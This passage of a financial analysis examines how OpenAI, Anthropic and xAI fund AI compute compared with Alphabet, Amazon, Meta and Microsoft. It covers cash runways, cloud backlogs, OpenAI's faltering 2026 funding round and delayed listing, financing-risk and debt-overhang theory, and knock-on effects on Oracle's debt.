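Developers have some control over how fast they spend their money. OpenAI's extra $25 billion of spending in 2026 was at least partly its own decision, and in the stress test its money lasts three or four months longer if it doesn't increase spending further. More than half of its 2025 spending went on research and development, which it can cut faster than a signed compute contract. It could also limit how much compute it gives the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free. If managers act early, the money would therefore last longer than the formula's estimate, though the company may end up less competitive.

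A developer that has just raised a lot of money may also shorten its runway by taking on new contracts, hiring more people or training a larger model. In the stress test, Anthropic's $242 billion would last until 2030 only if the company stopped signing new contracts now.

Obligations rise in steps because, as Sean notes, cloud suppliers earn their money only as they deliver capacity. A supplier may hand over a whole data hall in one month, which makes the bill jump. An estimate based on burn just before a jump can therefore be far too long. OpenAI's $100 billion would last nearly seven years at its burn rate in the first quarter of 2026, but only about 22 months at the average rate for the rest of the year.

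A late delivery has the opposite effect, because the bill also comes later. This helps a developer with weak sales, but does little for one that needs the capacity to serve waiting customers.

A company also loses bargaining power long before it runs out of cash. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in the bank in the autumn of 2026, yet it had to cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. It also shrank the funding round and gave investors more time to decide.

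Investors can also calculate how long a developer's cash will last. If they know that it has six months left, they can wait, ask for a lower price or demand more control. Suppliers may want payment in advance, which would make the cash run out even sooner. A large funding round can take months to arrange, so a developer with a year of cash may be able to turn down a bad offer for only about half that time. For OpenAI, the date by which it has to start negotiating may be more useful than the date its cash would run out. In the stress test with planned spending, it would have to start by early 2027, before its intended listing.

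### Earlier predictions that OpenAI would run short

Commentators have predicted OpenAI's financial failure several times. In July 2024, after The Information estimated that the company could lose $5 billion that year, some news outlets warned that it might run out of cash within 12 months. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October.

In November 2025 the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would fall $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030. In January 2026 the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby argued in the *New York Times* that the company could run out of money within 18 months. Two months later OpenAI closed its $122 billion funding round.

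OpenAI's cash burn has risen faster than its own forecasts, so these predictions didn't fail because it spent less than expected. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn about $17 billion in 2026. The company raised that forecast to $25 billion in February 2026 and is now on course for $45 billion, a level it had previously not expected to reach until 2028 (Pritchard, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026*).

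HSBC's estimate may prove too low. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, and its July forecast implies that it needs about $147 billion more. Together, these amounts total about $269 billion, although HSBC calculated its estimate differently.

The pessimists underestimated investors' willingness to fund OpenAI. Most of their warnings were that OpenAI would run out of money unless it raised more, and it did raise more. The warnings may still have been right about its costs, but the funding rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 show that a runway calculated without new funding has been a bad predictor of when OpenAI would fail, at least while investors expected AI companies to become more valuable.

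Mallaby's 18 months end in July 2027. If OpenAI meets its own forecasts, it will still have more than $60 billion then, even without the current round. It would have less than $20 billion only in the harshest case of the stress test, in which revenue is a quarter lower and OpenAI doesn't cut its planned spending.

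## How established technology firms pay for AI

Google DeepMind doesn't raise its own money, so calculating a runway for it isn't useful. Alphabet's managers set its budget, and the money comes from the cash that Search, YouTube and Google Cloud generate for the whole company. Meta's AI group gets its budget in the same way. The leaders of these groups have to convince a few executives to fund them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to convince outside investors and lenders, who can put their money elsewhere.

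The table compares four large technology firms with the two independent developers for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars. Amazon's three cash figures are quarterly averages over the year to September, and Anthropic's are averages over the first half of 2026. OpenAI's free cash flow is its average forecast burn for April to December. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | S&P credit rating, late 2025 |
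|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 127.6 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | AA+ |
| Microsoft | 92.3 | 45.9 | — | — | — | AAA |
| Amazon | 201.9 | 28.1 | 42.1 | 52.7 | −10.6 | AA |
| Meta | 64.6 | 13.0 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | AA− |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | −13.5 | — | — | −13.8 | None |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | None known |

Alphabet's cash figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The other large firms' figures come from Amazon (2026), Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, Meta (2026) and *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026).

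The four large firms together made about $128 billion in operating profit in three months, more than the $117.6 billion that Anthropic received from its listing.

Established technology firms' profits make their finances look stronger than they are, because the firms deduct the cost of new servers gradually. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion in depreciation, the share of the cost of past purchases charged to that quarter. Depreciation will keep rising as the new servers come into use.

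Alphabet has also promised to pay more than Anthropic has. At the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for chips and other components, and $130.5 billion of leases that had not begun, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The next table compares the two companies in billions of dollars, except in the last row. Anthropic's total in the third row includes leases already in use.

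| | Alphabet | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and similar holdings | 155 at 30 June | About 242, counting the November listing |
| Leases not yet begun | 130.5 at 30 September | 321.4 at 30 June |
| Purchase commitments and leases | 1,055 | 901 |
| Yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate | 510 | 68 |
| Promises as a multiple of that revenue | 2.1 | 13 |

If they had no other costs, Alphabet would need about two years of its current revenue to meet its spending commitments, and Anthropic would need 13.

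### Spending more than the business brings in

Until recently, the large firms paid for AI out of spare cash. In 2026, three of the four reported spending more than their businesses brought in.

Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later, which was 121% of the cash its operations generated. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Part of the shortfall was temporary, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine in July and is building up a stock of its TPU chips to sell to other companies. Without the fine, the shortfall would have been about $3.9 billion. But Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year, so the shortfall is likely to grow.

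Amazon had free cash flow of −$42.4 billion over the year to September, compared with $14.8 billion the year before. Its operations brought in 29% more cash, but its spending on equipment rose by $94.8 billion. It still expects to spend $220 billion this year, and its shares fell 7% after it published its results, D'Innocenzio reported. Meta's deficit was smaller, at $2.1 billion, but EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) puts its planned capital spending for 2026 at $135 billion to $145 billion. Microsoft's spending is also rising, according to Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026), but it still returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the quarter.

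Those payments to shareholders are a cushion, because a company can stop buying back its own shares long before it has to cut anything else. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter, and it sold $12.4 billion of new shares and $28.7 billion of bonds. These sales raised more than four times what it needed to cover the quarter's deficit.

Alphabet had also sold $51.8 billion of bonds in the first half of the year, according to Alphabet (2026). It borrowed in six currencies, and some of the sterling bonds don't fall due until 2126. Its long-term debt rose from $49 billion to $101 billion in six months, and the third-quarter bonds took it to about $130 billion. Interest cost it $1.3 billion in the second quarter, about five times as much as a year earlier, but it earned slightly more than that on its savings.

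Alphabet now also has to persuade outsiders to provide money, but the companies differ in how much they would have to change if outsiders refused. The following table shows how much each company would have to cut spending to bring its free cash flow back to zero if its income stayed the same. The cut is to capital expenditure for the large firms and to total spending for OpenAI.

| Company | Cut needed |
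|---|---|
| Meta | 6% |
| Alphabet | 18% |
| Amazon | 20% |
| OpenAI | 58% |

Alphabet could make that cut by returning to roughly what it was spending in the spring, while OpenAI would have to change its business fundamentally. Even Alphabet might find it hard to cut quickly, because it has already signed contracts for much of the equipment. Its purchase commitments rose by $217 billion between June and September.

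### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX falls between the two groups. It can fund xAI with income from rockets and satellite internet, much as Alphabet funds Google DeepMind with income from advertising, so xAI doesn't have to raise its own money. But SpaceX lost money in 2025 and didn't have much money to spare until its June listing raised $75 billion. Investors bought shares in the whole company, and SpaceX's managers can decide how much of the money goes to xAI.

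SpaceX has since begun to pay for AI computing in another way, by renting computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. One customer, probably Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the third quarter, more than a quarter of SpaceX's revenue for all of 2025. At the full price of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year, roughly twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

Anthropic will soon be able to leave at short notice, so SpaceX can't rely on this income the way Alphabet relies on Search. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would get the chips back and could use them for Grok, but it would need another way to pay for them. xAI's funding therefore depends partly on whether investors and customers keep paying Anthropic.

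### What oil companies did in 1986

A company's head office can take cash from some divisions and give it to others, a system economists call an internal capital market. In theory, a good project should get funded even when the rest of the company is having a bad year, because head office can always borrow to pay for it.

This is hard to test. Companies with plenty of cash usually invest more, but they may simply have better projects. In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), the economist Owen Lamont got around this problem by studying oil companies that also owned businesses with little connection to oil. Mobil, for example, owned the department-store chain Montgomery Ward. The price of crude oil fell from about $27 a barrel in December 1985 to about $13 in April 1986, leaving oil companies with much less cash. Cheap oil didn't make a department store a worse investment, so if an oil company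 cut spending on one, lack of cash was the likely reason.

Lamont studied 40 non-oil divisions of 26 oil companies, leaving out businesses that a fall in oil prices would hurt directly. He compared the change in each division's capital spending, relative to its sales, with the change at a typical company in the same industry.

The oil companies cut investment in these divisions significantly more than other companies in the same industries cut theirs. They made most of the cuts in divisions they had been subsidising in 1985, meaning those that invested more than they earned. Many of the parent companies were large and could borrow easily, but they still passed some of the shock on to these divisions.

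The study covers one shock and a small number of companies, and it can't show whether the cuts were a mistake. The oil companies may have been too generous in 1985, when they had more cash than they could sensibly use, and the fall in oil prices may have forced them to be stricter. Either way, being profitable or promising did not fully protect a division from trouble elsewhere in the company.

### If advertising profits fell

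Google Services, the part of Alphabet that includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the third quarter. Google Cloud made another $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's total operating profit was $40.6 billion, so the rest of the company lost about $9.7 billion. That includes the cost of developing its general-purpose AI models, its experimental businesses such as the Waymo self-driving cars, and some legal costs.

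If profit at Google Services fell by 25%, Alphabet would earn about $9.8 billion less each quarter, roughly the cost of all those other activities. Lamont's result suggests that Alphabet wouldn't cover the whole shortfall by borrowing, and that the largest cuts would fall on the divisions that depend on money from the others, which seem to include Google DeepMind.

But AI is more closely tied to Google's main business than a department store was to Mobil's. Google uses DeepMind's models in Search and sells them through its cloud business, so cutting the research could reduce profits elsewhere. Alphabet's response would also depend on the cause of the fall. If people left Search for ChatGPT, Alphabet would have a reason to spend more on AI. If a recession made advertisers cut their budgets, which would be closer to what happened in 1986, Alphabet would probably keep funding the models its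 products depend on and look for savings in research with no foreseeable product.

Meta depends even more on advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. It doesn't have a cloud business on the scale of Google's to help pay for its data centres. Its operating profit fell by 37% from a year earlier, yet it raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast to $135 billion. Meta's advertising revenue rose by 26%, so this doesn't really test Lamont's finding. Profit fell because costs rose by 68%, partly from AI and partly from billions of dollars in legal settlements, which Gerut (2026) describes in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

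Meta kept increasing its subsidy to Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, even after its own profit fell. In 2022 Meta's revenue fell slightly and its operating profit fell by more than a third, and that November it laid off 11,000 people. Reality Labs, which had very little revenue, lost $13.7 billion that year and $16.1 billion the next. Mark Zuckerberg believed in the project and controls most of the shareholder votes, so other investors couldn't make him stop funding it. The division's protection depended on his support, and in January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of its staff while moving money towards AI.

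### How far the large firms depend on the independents

Independent AI developers are now among the large technology firms' biggest customers, so the two sources of funding are partly connected. Cloud companies publish their backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. In the second quarter of 2026, the backlogs of Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle came to $2.3 trillion, according to Evans, who founded the industry publication Cloud Wars.

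The Information reported earlier in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for more than half of cloud companies' backlogs, which then totaled about $2 trillion (quoted in Parekh, *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*). telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI* gives the share from the same report as roughly half.

Judging by the contracts with published sizes, the share is large, but not quite that large. The table compares Anthropic's minimums, as given by Sean, with each supplier's latest backlog, in billions of dollars.

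| Supplier | Backlog | Anthropic's minimum | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 568 at 30 September | 121.3 | 21% |
| Amazon | 496 at 30 June | 110.0 | 22% |
| Microsoft | 677 at 30 September | 44.9 | 7% |

Adding OpenAI's $250 billion promise to Microsoft and its reported $300 billion contract with Oracle brings the two developers' total to about $826 billion, or 36% of the $2.3 trillion. OpenAI's contract with Amazon would raise the share. Some of the gap may also be money the developers expect to pay but aren't required to. The Information put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years, well above the contractual minimum.

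Backlogs are revenue expected in future years, and the large firms depend less on these two customers for their current revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which is as much as OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter. Microsoft's Azure cloud platform brought in $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). OpenAI's payment equals about 30% of that, although some of it may have been for things other than Azure. But it is only 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. If Microsoft had lost the $10 billion and saved nothing on costs, it would still have made an operating profit of about $36 billion.

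The large firms take a risk by building capacity for future sales. Alphabet expects to turn just over half of its June backlog into revenue within two years, and it has to buy the chips and lease the buildings first. If a developer then couldn't pay, Alphabet would still own or rent the capacity meant for that developer. It could use the chips for its own products, but, like Broadcom, it would struggle to find new customers if demand for AI had collapsed.

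Alphabet has also guaranteed other companies' payments for data centres and power equipment. These guarantees totalled $98.5 billion by the end of September, up from about $51 billion in June. If a data centre's tenant stopped paying rent, Alphabet would have to cover it, but it could take over the building or find another tenant.

Investors have noticed how closely suppliers depend on these customers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Oracle's shares fell 6% and CoreWeave's fell 8% on 8 October, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's run-rate was $20 billion lower than investors had thought. The gap reportedly came from how investors had counted sales through cloud partners, so OpenAI hadn't necessarily lost any business.

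### Gains that don't pay for chips

The large firms also own parts of the independent developers, and changes in the value of those shares now move the firms' reported profits by tens of billions of dollars. Amazon gained $50.5 billion on Anthropic in the second quarter, more than its operating profit for any quarter up to then. In the same quarter, Alphabet had revenue of $119.8 billion and recorded a $99.0 billion gain on its shareholdings, including $77.4 billion from private companies. One unnamed company, almost certainly Anthropic, makes up most of Alphabet's private holdings.

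Such gains can quickly turn into losses. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter. Anthropic was still private then, and Alphabet generally revalues private shares only when someone trades them, so listed shares such as its stake in SpaceX probably caused most of the loss. Gains on shareholdings also make net profits hard to compare from year to year. Amazon's operating profit rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, but its net profit fell slightly because the year-earlier figure included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

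Now that Anthropic has listed, Alphabet will eventually be able to turn its gain into cash by selling shares. If it still owns about the 14% that Cape Fear Advisors estimated, its stake was worth roughly $200 billion at the listing price. Alphabet also held $94.1 billion of SpaceX shares in June, with restrictions on when it could sell them. Together, those stakes are worth more than its cash and bonds. But they would be a poor reserve against a fall in the AI market, because they would lose value as its cloud business lost customers.

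Alphabet has also promised up to $20 billion of further funding to a private company it doesn't name, if that company meets certain milestones by 2030. The company would have to be doing well to meet them, so the promise is unlikely to hurt Alphabet in a crisis.

### Which source of money is safer

If investors lost interest in AI but customers kept paying, the large firms would be much safer. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could return to positive free cash flow with cuts of a fifth or less. Anthropic could also keep going for some time on the money from its listing. OpenAI would be in the most trouble, because it needs outside money to carry out its plans.

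If demand for AI itself fell, independent developers would lose nearly all of their income growth. Cloud companies would lose customers, write down their shares in those developers and be left with spare chips. But people would still search, shop and use office software, so the large firms would almost certainly survive. It is less clear whether their AI groups would keep their budgets, because managers would have less money and less reason to spend it on AI.

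Independent AI developers are less exposed to shocks unrelated to AI. An advertising recession or a court order to break up Google's advertising business would take money from Google DeepMind's parent company but barely affect Anthropic. Either might help Anthropic by making Google a weaker competitor.

Independent AI developers are less likely than a division of a larger company to lose their funding because executives change their minds. Anthropic's investors bought shares in an AI company, so its managers can't move the money into an unrelated business without abandoning what those investors paid for. Investors who have put billions into OpenAI have a reason to rescue it, if only to protect their stakes. Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders who would lose money if Alphabet cut its budget. DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to negotiate more legal independence from Google, and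 Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. Alphabet could cut the group's budget in routine planning, and the public might not learn of it until researchers began to leave.

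## How investors withdraw and how the effect spreads

Investors who lose confidence in a developer can seldom get their money back. Shares carry no right to repayment, so a shareholder who wants to leave has to find a buyer, and the sale doesn't reduce the developer's cash. Investors who think a company misled them can sue. *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a Manhattan judge has let bondholders go ahead with a case against Oracle over its dependence on OpenAI. But lawsuits are slow, and most investors who want to pull back stop providing new money instead.

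The table lists the main forms of withdrawal, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Form | What the developer loses | Closest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller round | Some of the new money | OpenAI cut its target by $10 billion |
| Lower price | A larger share of the company for the same money | OpenAI cut its target valuation by $150 billion |
| Delayed listing | Money from public shareholders, for months or longer | OpenAI moved its listing to 2027 |
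| Unmet condition | Money it had been counting on | None known, but $15 billion from Amazon depends on how fast Amazon delivers capacity to Anthropic |
| Refused credit | The means to lease or build new capacity | None known among the largest developers |
| Supplier demands for security | Cash it already has | Anthropic made a deposit for Broadcom's benefit |

A supplier that demands a $5 billion deposit reduces a developer's available cash as much as a $5 billion loss would. A sudden demand for a much larger deposit would be a sign of distress, but a deposit alone isn't, since Anthropic agreed to its deposit while it was growing fast.

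### OpenAI's autumn round

In September 2026 OpenAI began seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). According to Reuters, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*, OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic listed so that investors couldn't compare it directly with the figures in Anthropic's prospectus.

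By 2 November OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it sought, according to *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026), and it lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Four days later investors wired it $11 billion, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That $11 billion therefore counts as received capital. No investor is known to have signed for the other $9 billion, and by 1 December OpenAI had given investors more time to decide.

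The expected investors include SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the venture capital firm Sequoia. A financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

The lower price costs OpenAI's shareholders little. If both valuations include the new money, $20 billion buys 1.6% of the company at $1.25 trillion and 1.4% at $1.4 trillion, a difference worth about $2 billion. The new price is also 47% higher than the one investors paid in March. The bigger problems are the missing money and what the next group of investors will infer from the shortfall.

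### Why investors held back

Investors complained that OpenAI discloses too little about its accounts and spends cash too quickly, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). They also remembered that it had corrected its run-rate by nearly $20 billion.

Anthropic's listing made OpenAI's valuation harder to defend. Anthropic raised a record sum, but at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion investors had first expected. 虎嗅网's *警惕OpenAI，成为AI产业下一个“大雷* (2026), a Chinese analysis, compares each company's value with its forecast revenue for 2027. OpenAI's target valuation is 11.9 times that revenue, while Anthropic's market value on 1 December was 11.2 times. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $1.18 trillion.

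The comparison is rough because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, and counting them the same way would raise Anthropic's multiple. But OpenAI loses far more on each dollar of sales, which would normally make investors pay less for it. Dina reports that one investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that their values shouldn't be "within 20 per cent of one another", but OpenAI's target was 17% below Anthropic's listing value.

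Reports disagree about how Anthropic's shares have done since its listing. The *Financial Times* put the company's value at $1.4 trillion in early December, slightly below its value at listing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, wrote on 4 December that the shares were 45% above the listing price and that this could help OpenAI. A 45% rise would make Anthropic worth about $2.2 trillion, well above the *Financial Times* figure, so it is probably a mistake.

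Some of investors' reluctance has little to do with OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% of all the money that start-ups worldwide raised in the first half of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures that 虎嗅网 cites, and few investors can keep investing such large sums. AI companies and their suppliers have also issued more than $500 billion of debt this year. US inflation has risen and investors expect higher interest rates, which make safer investments more attractive.

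OpenAI replied that its run-rate had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that its run-rate from business customers had doubled. It also said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying.

Two days after that reply appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's run-rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. Both accounts can be right if growth was fast until September and then stopped. A run-rate of $50 billion would still bring in $12.5 billion a quarter, close to OpenAI's fourth-quarter forecast of nearly $13 billion. Its forecast of $105 billion for 2027 now looks much harder to reach. If revenue that year were 20% lower, at $84 billion, OpenAI would be worth about $940 billion at Anthropic's multiple.

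### Why the listing moved to 2027

OpenAI filed its confidential draft in June and at first expected to list in 2026. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027, and people have given three different reasons for the delay.

On 25 June Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO because technology shares were volatile (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026)). A few days later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described Sam Altman as holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Altman gave a third reason in September, after a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic set off widespread alarm about AI safety. He told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public".

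Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present concerns. OpenAI was already considering delaying its IPO more than two months before the September alarm, so safety fears probably didn't prompt the idea, though they may have strengthened the case for waiting.

The delay was OpenAI's own decision, so it is a less clear case of investors withdrawing than the smaller round. But OpenAI would have had less reason to wait if public investors had been eager to pay the price it wanted. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improves.

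The possibility that OpenAI will list below the $1.25 trillion valuation of its current round makes that round harder to fill. Someone who invests $100 million at that valuation would have shares worth about $80 million if OpenAI listed at $1 trillion. An investor who expects that would do better to wait for the listing. If enough investors wait, the round will fall short of its target, which makes a low listing price more likely.

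### How one refusal leads to another

Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf's *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017) examines financing risk, the danger that a sound project fails because later investors don't provide the money it needs to continue. An investor who fears this may refuse to fund the project now, even if they think it is good.

Suppose Lantern, the invented developer, needs $100 million from one investor this year and another $100 million from a second investor next year to finish a product worth $300 million. The two investors would share the $300 million equally. If next year's money doesn't arrive, Lantern has to stop, and this year's investor gets back only $20 million from the sale of the equipment.

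| Chance that next year's investor pays | What this year's investor can expect back, in millions of dollars | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 137 | Invest |
| 62% | 101 | Barely worth it |
| 50% | 85 | Refuse |

The product is equally good in every row. Only the investor's belief about someone else has changed.

This year's investor would have little to fear if next year's round were certain to be the last, because next year's investor could put in $100 million and get back $150 million. The fear is reasonable if next year's investor might have no money to spare, or if the product will need another round after that. Frontier developers have no obvious last round because they keep needing money for larger models.

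Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that companies can protect themselves from a funding shortage by raising more money at the start, but investors who pay everything at once give up the option to stop if early results are bad. The most experimental companies benefit most from being funded in stages, so a shortage of funding hurts them most. Anthropic's $117.6 billion listing gave it the protection of money raised in advance, while OpenAI still has to return to investors.

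Some of OpenAI's investors also depend on its valuation. 虎嗅网 reports that SoftBank borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares in August and sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds in September to help pay for its investment. If OpenAI's valuation fell, SoftBank's lenders could offer it worse terms, and it would have less money for the funding round it is expected to join.

Debt can also stop a good investment, a problem economists now call debt overhang. Stewart Myers explained it in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). Suppose Lantern owes its lenders $100 million but its assets are worth only $60 million. A new project would cost $30 million and add $45 million of value, for a profit of $15 million. Lantern would then be worth $105 million, of which the lenders would take $100 million. Whoever put in the $30 million would get back at most $5 million, so nobody would invest.

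The lenders can solve this by accepting less. If they cut the debt to $70 million, they get $10 million more than Lantern could pay without the project. The new investor puts in $30 million and gets $35 million.

OpenAI had no debt in June, so this isn't its main problem yet. But by July it had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments, according to a report by The Information that Deutscher cites. Take-or-pay contracts work like debt if the computing power becomes worth less than the agreed price, because new investors' money would then go to suppliers for capacity that OpenAI couldn't use profitably. While compute is scarce, the contracts may be worth at least what they cost.

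### One delay through the whole chain

If OpenAI put off its listing again, until 2028, only the money from the listing itself would be delayed, because Amazon has already paid the contingent money that a delay could once have postponed. OpenAI would need more private investment or loans in the meantime, and borrowing is expensive for it because it has no credit rating.

Lenders would also charge OpenAI's suppliers more. They have already started with Oracle, which has to borrow to build data centres before OpenAI pays to use them. On 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's flat revenue, the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record 3.88% of the amount insured, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026). A year earlier it was under 0.6%, according to the analyst Dubitsky's *AI Patient Zero* (2026).

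If lenders usually lose 60% of their money in a default, the 3.88% premium would cover a default risk of roughly 6.5% a year, or slightly more than one in four over five years. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also want to be paid for taking the risk.

Oracle is close to losing the rating that lets many cautious investors hold its bonds. S&P rates it one step above "junk", the grade for risky borrowers, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

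The owners of data centres and leased chips would be next to worry. Oracle has signed about $288 billion of leases that haven't started, nearly all for data centres. The leases last 15 to 19 years, but OpenAI's contract covers only five. If OpenAI didn't renew, Oracle would need another tenant for at least ten years. In September traders quoted an $18 billion loan for one of Oracle's data-centre projects, in New Mexico, at 89% to 91% of its face value. That discount gives lenders a reason to ask for a stronger company's guarantee before they finance another site. Nvidia's talks about a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI suggest how large such guarantees could become.

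A cloud company's expected revenue would fall too. Oracle has $664 billion of contracted future sales, and Dubitsky estimates that about 45% depend on OpenAI. If OpenAI bought only half of what it agreed to, Oracle would lose about $30 billion in revenue a year for five years, which is about as much as its whole cloud infrastructure business now brings in.

On 4 December Oracle's shares fell by 8% to 9%, Nvidia's by about 8% and CoreWeave's by about 12%. OpenAI's revenue was one cause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, and Forlini reports that this also unsettled investors.

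So far, the damage has mostly been to companies that borrow heavily. In the three months to early December, the extra interest that investors demand on Oracle's bonds rose by 1.78 percentage points, compared with a median rise of 0.15 points for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. In September, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) linked Oracle's troubles to wider worries about data-centre debt, but bond investors still see the largest firms as much safer.

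These prices also reflect investors' fear, and OpenAI isn't known to have cancelled any part of its contract with Oracle. Oracle said on 20 November that it had all the funding it needed to fulfil the contract. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year.

### What could stop the spread

A developer with enough cash can wait for a better offer. OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September, before the $11 billion arrived. On its own forecasts, that should last well over a year. A person familiar with its finances told *Fortune* that it had $130 billion "on its balance sheet", but this figure may include assets that it can't quickly spend.

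Suppliers could also accept less, as Lantern's lenders did. Oracle would probably rather let OpenAI pay later or take less capacity than lose its largest customer and be left with the leases. Broadcom has already agreed to take notes instead of cash for some of Anthropic's rent. But OpenAI has many suppliers, and each would prefer that the others make concessions. If Oracle cut its price, OpenAI could use the savings to pay Microsoft in full, and Microsoft would benefit at Oracle's expense. A deal therefore works best if all the large suppliers agree at once, which is hard to arrange before a crisis.

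A larger company could realistically buy a small developer in trouble. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up that had raised more than $1 billion, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models. OpenAI is far too expensive for that kind of deal at its current price. Even if its value fell by four-fifths, a buyer would have to find $250 billion, take on its compute contracts and persuade competition regulators to approve the deal.

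Governments could provide money or guarantees. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the US government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. With a federal guarantee, lenders would be more willing to finance chips and would charge less interest. After an outcry, Friar said OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop. Altman wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

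David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. That is a good argument for letting a badly run developer fail, but a weaker one if they all lose their funding together.

OpenAI had already asked for other kinds of help. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. It also suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers in the AI supply chain. Altman distinguished between guarantees for American chip factories, which OpenAI had discussed with the government, and guarantees for its own data centres.

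The government has since supported AI's power supply. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. The government is not publicly known to have guaranteed any frontier developer's own debts. This could change in a crisis, since AI investment now drives much of US economic growth. In September 2008 US authorities let the bank Lehman Brothers fail but rescued the insurer AIG a day later.

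### The telecoms collapse of 2000 to 2002

In the late 1990s, new phone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for demand they expected within a few years. They needed new money before the networks could pay for themselves, and from 2000 investors stopped providing it.

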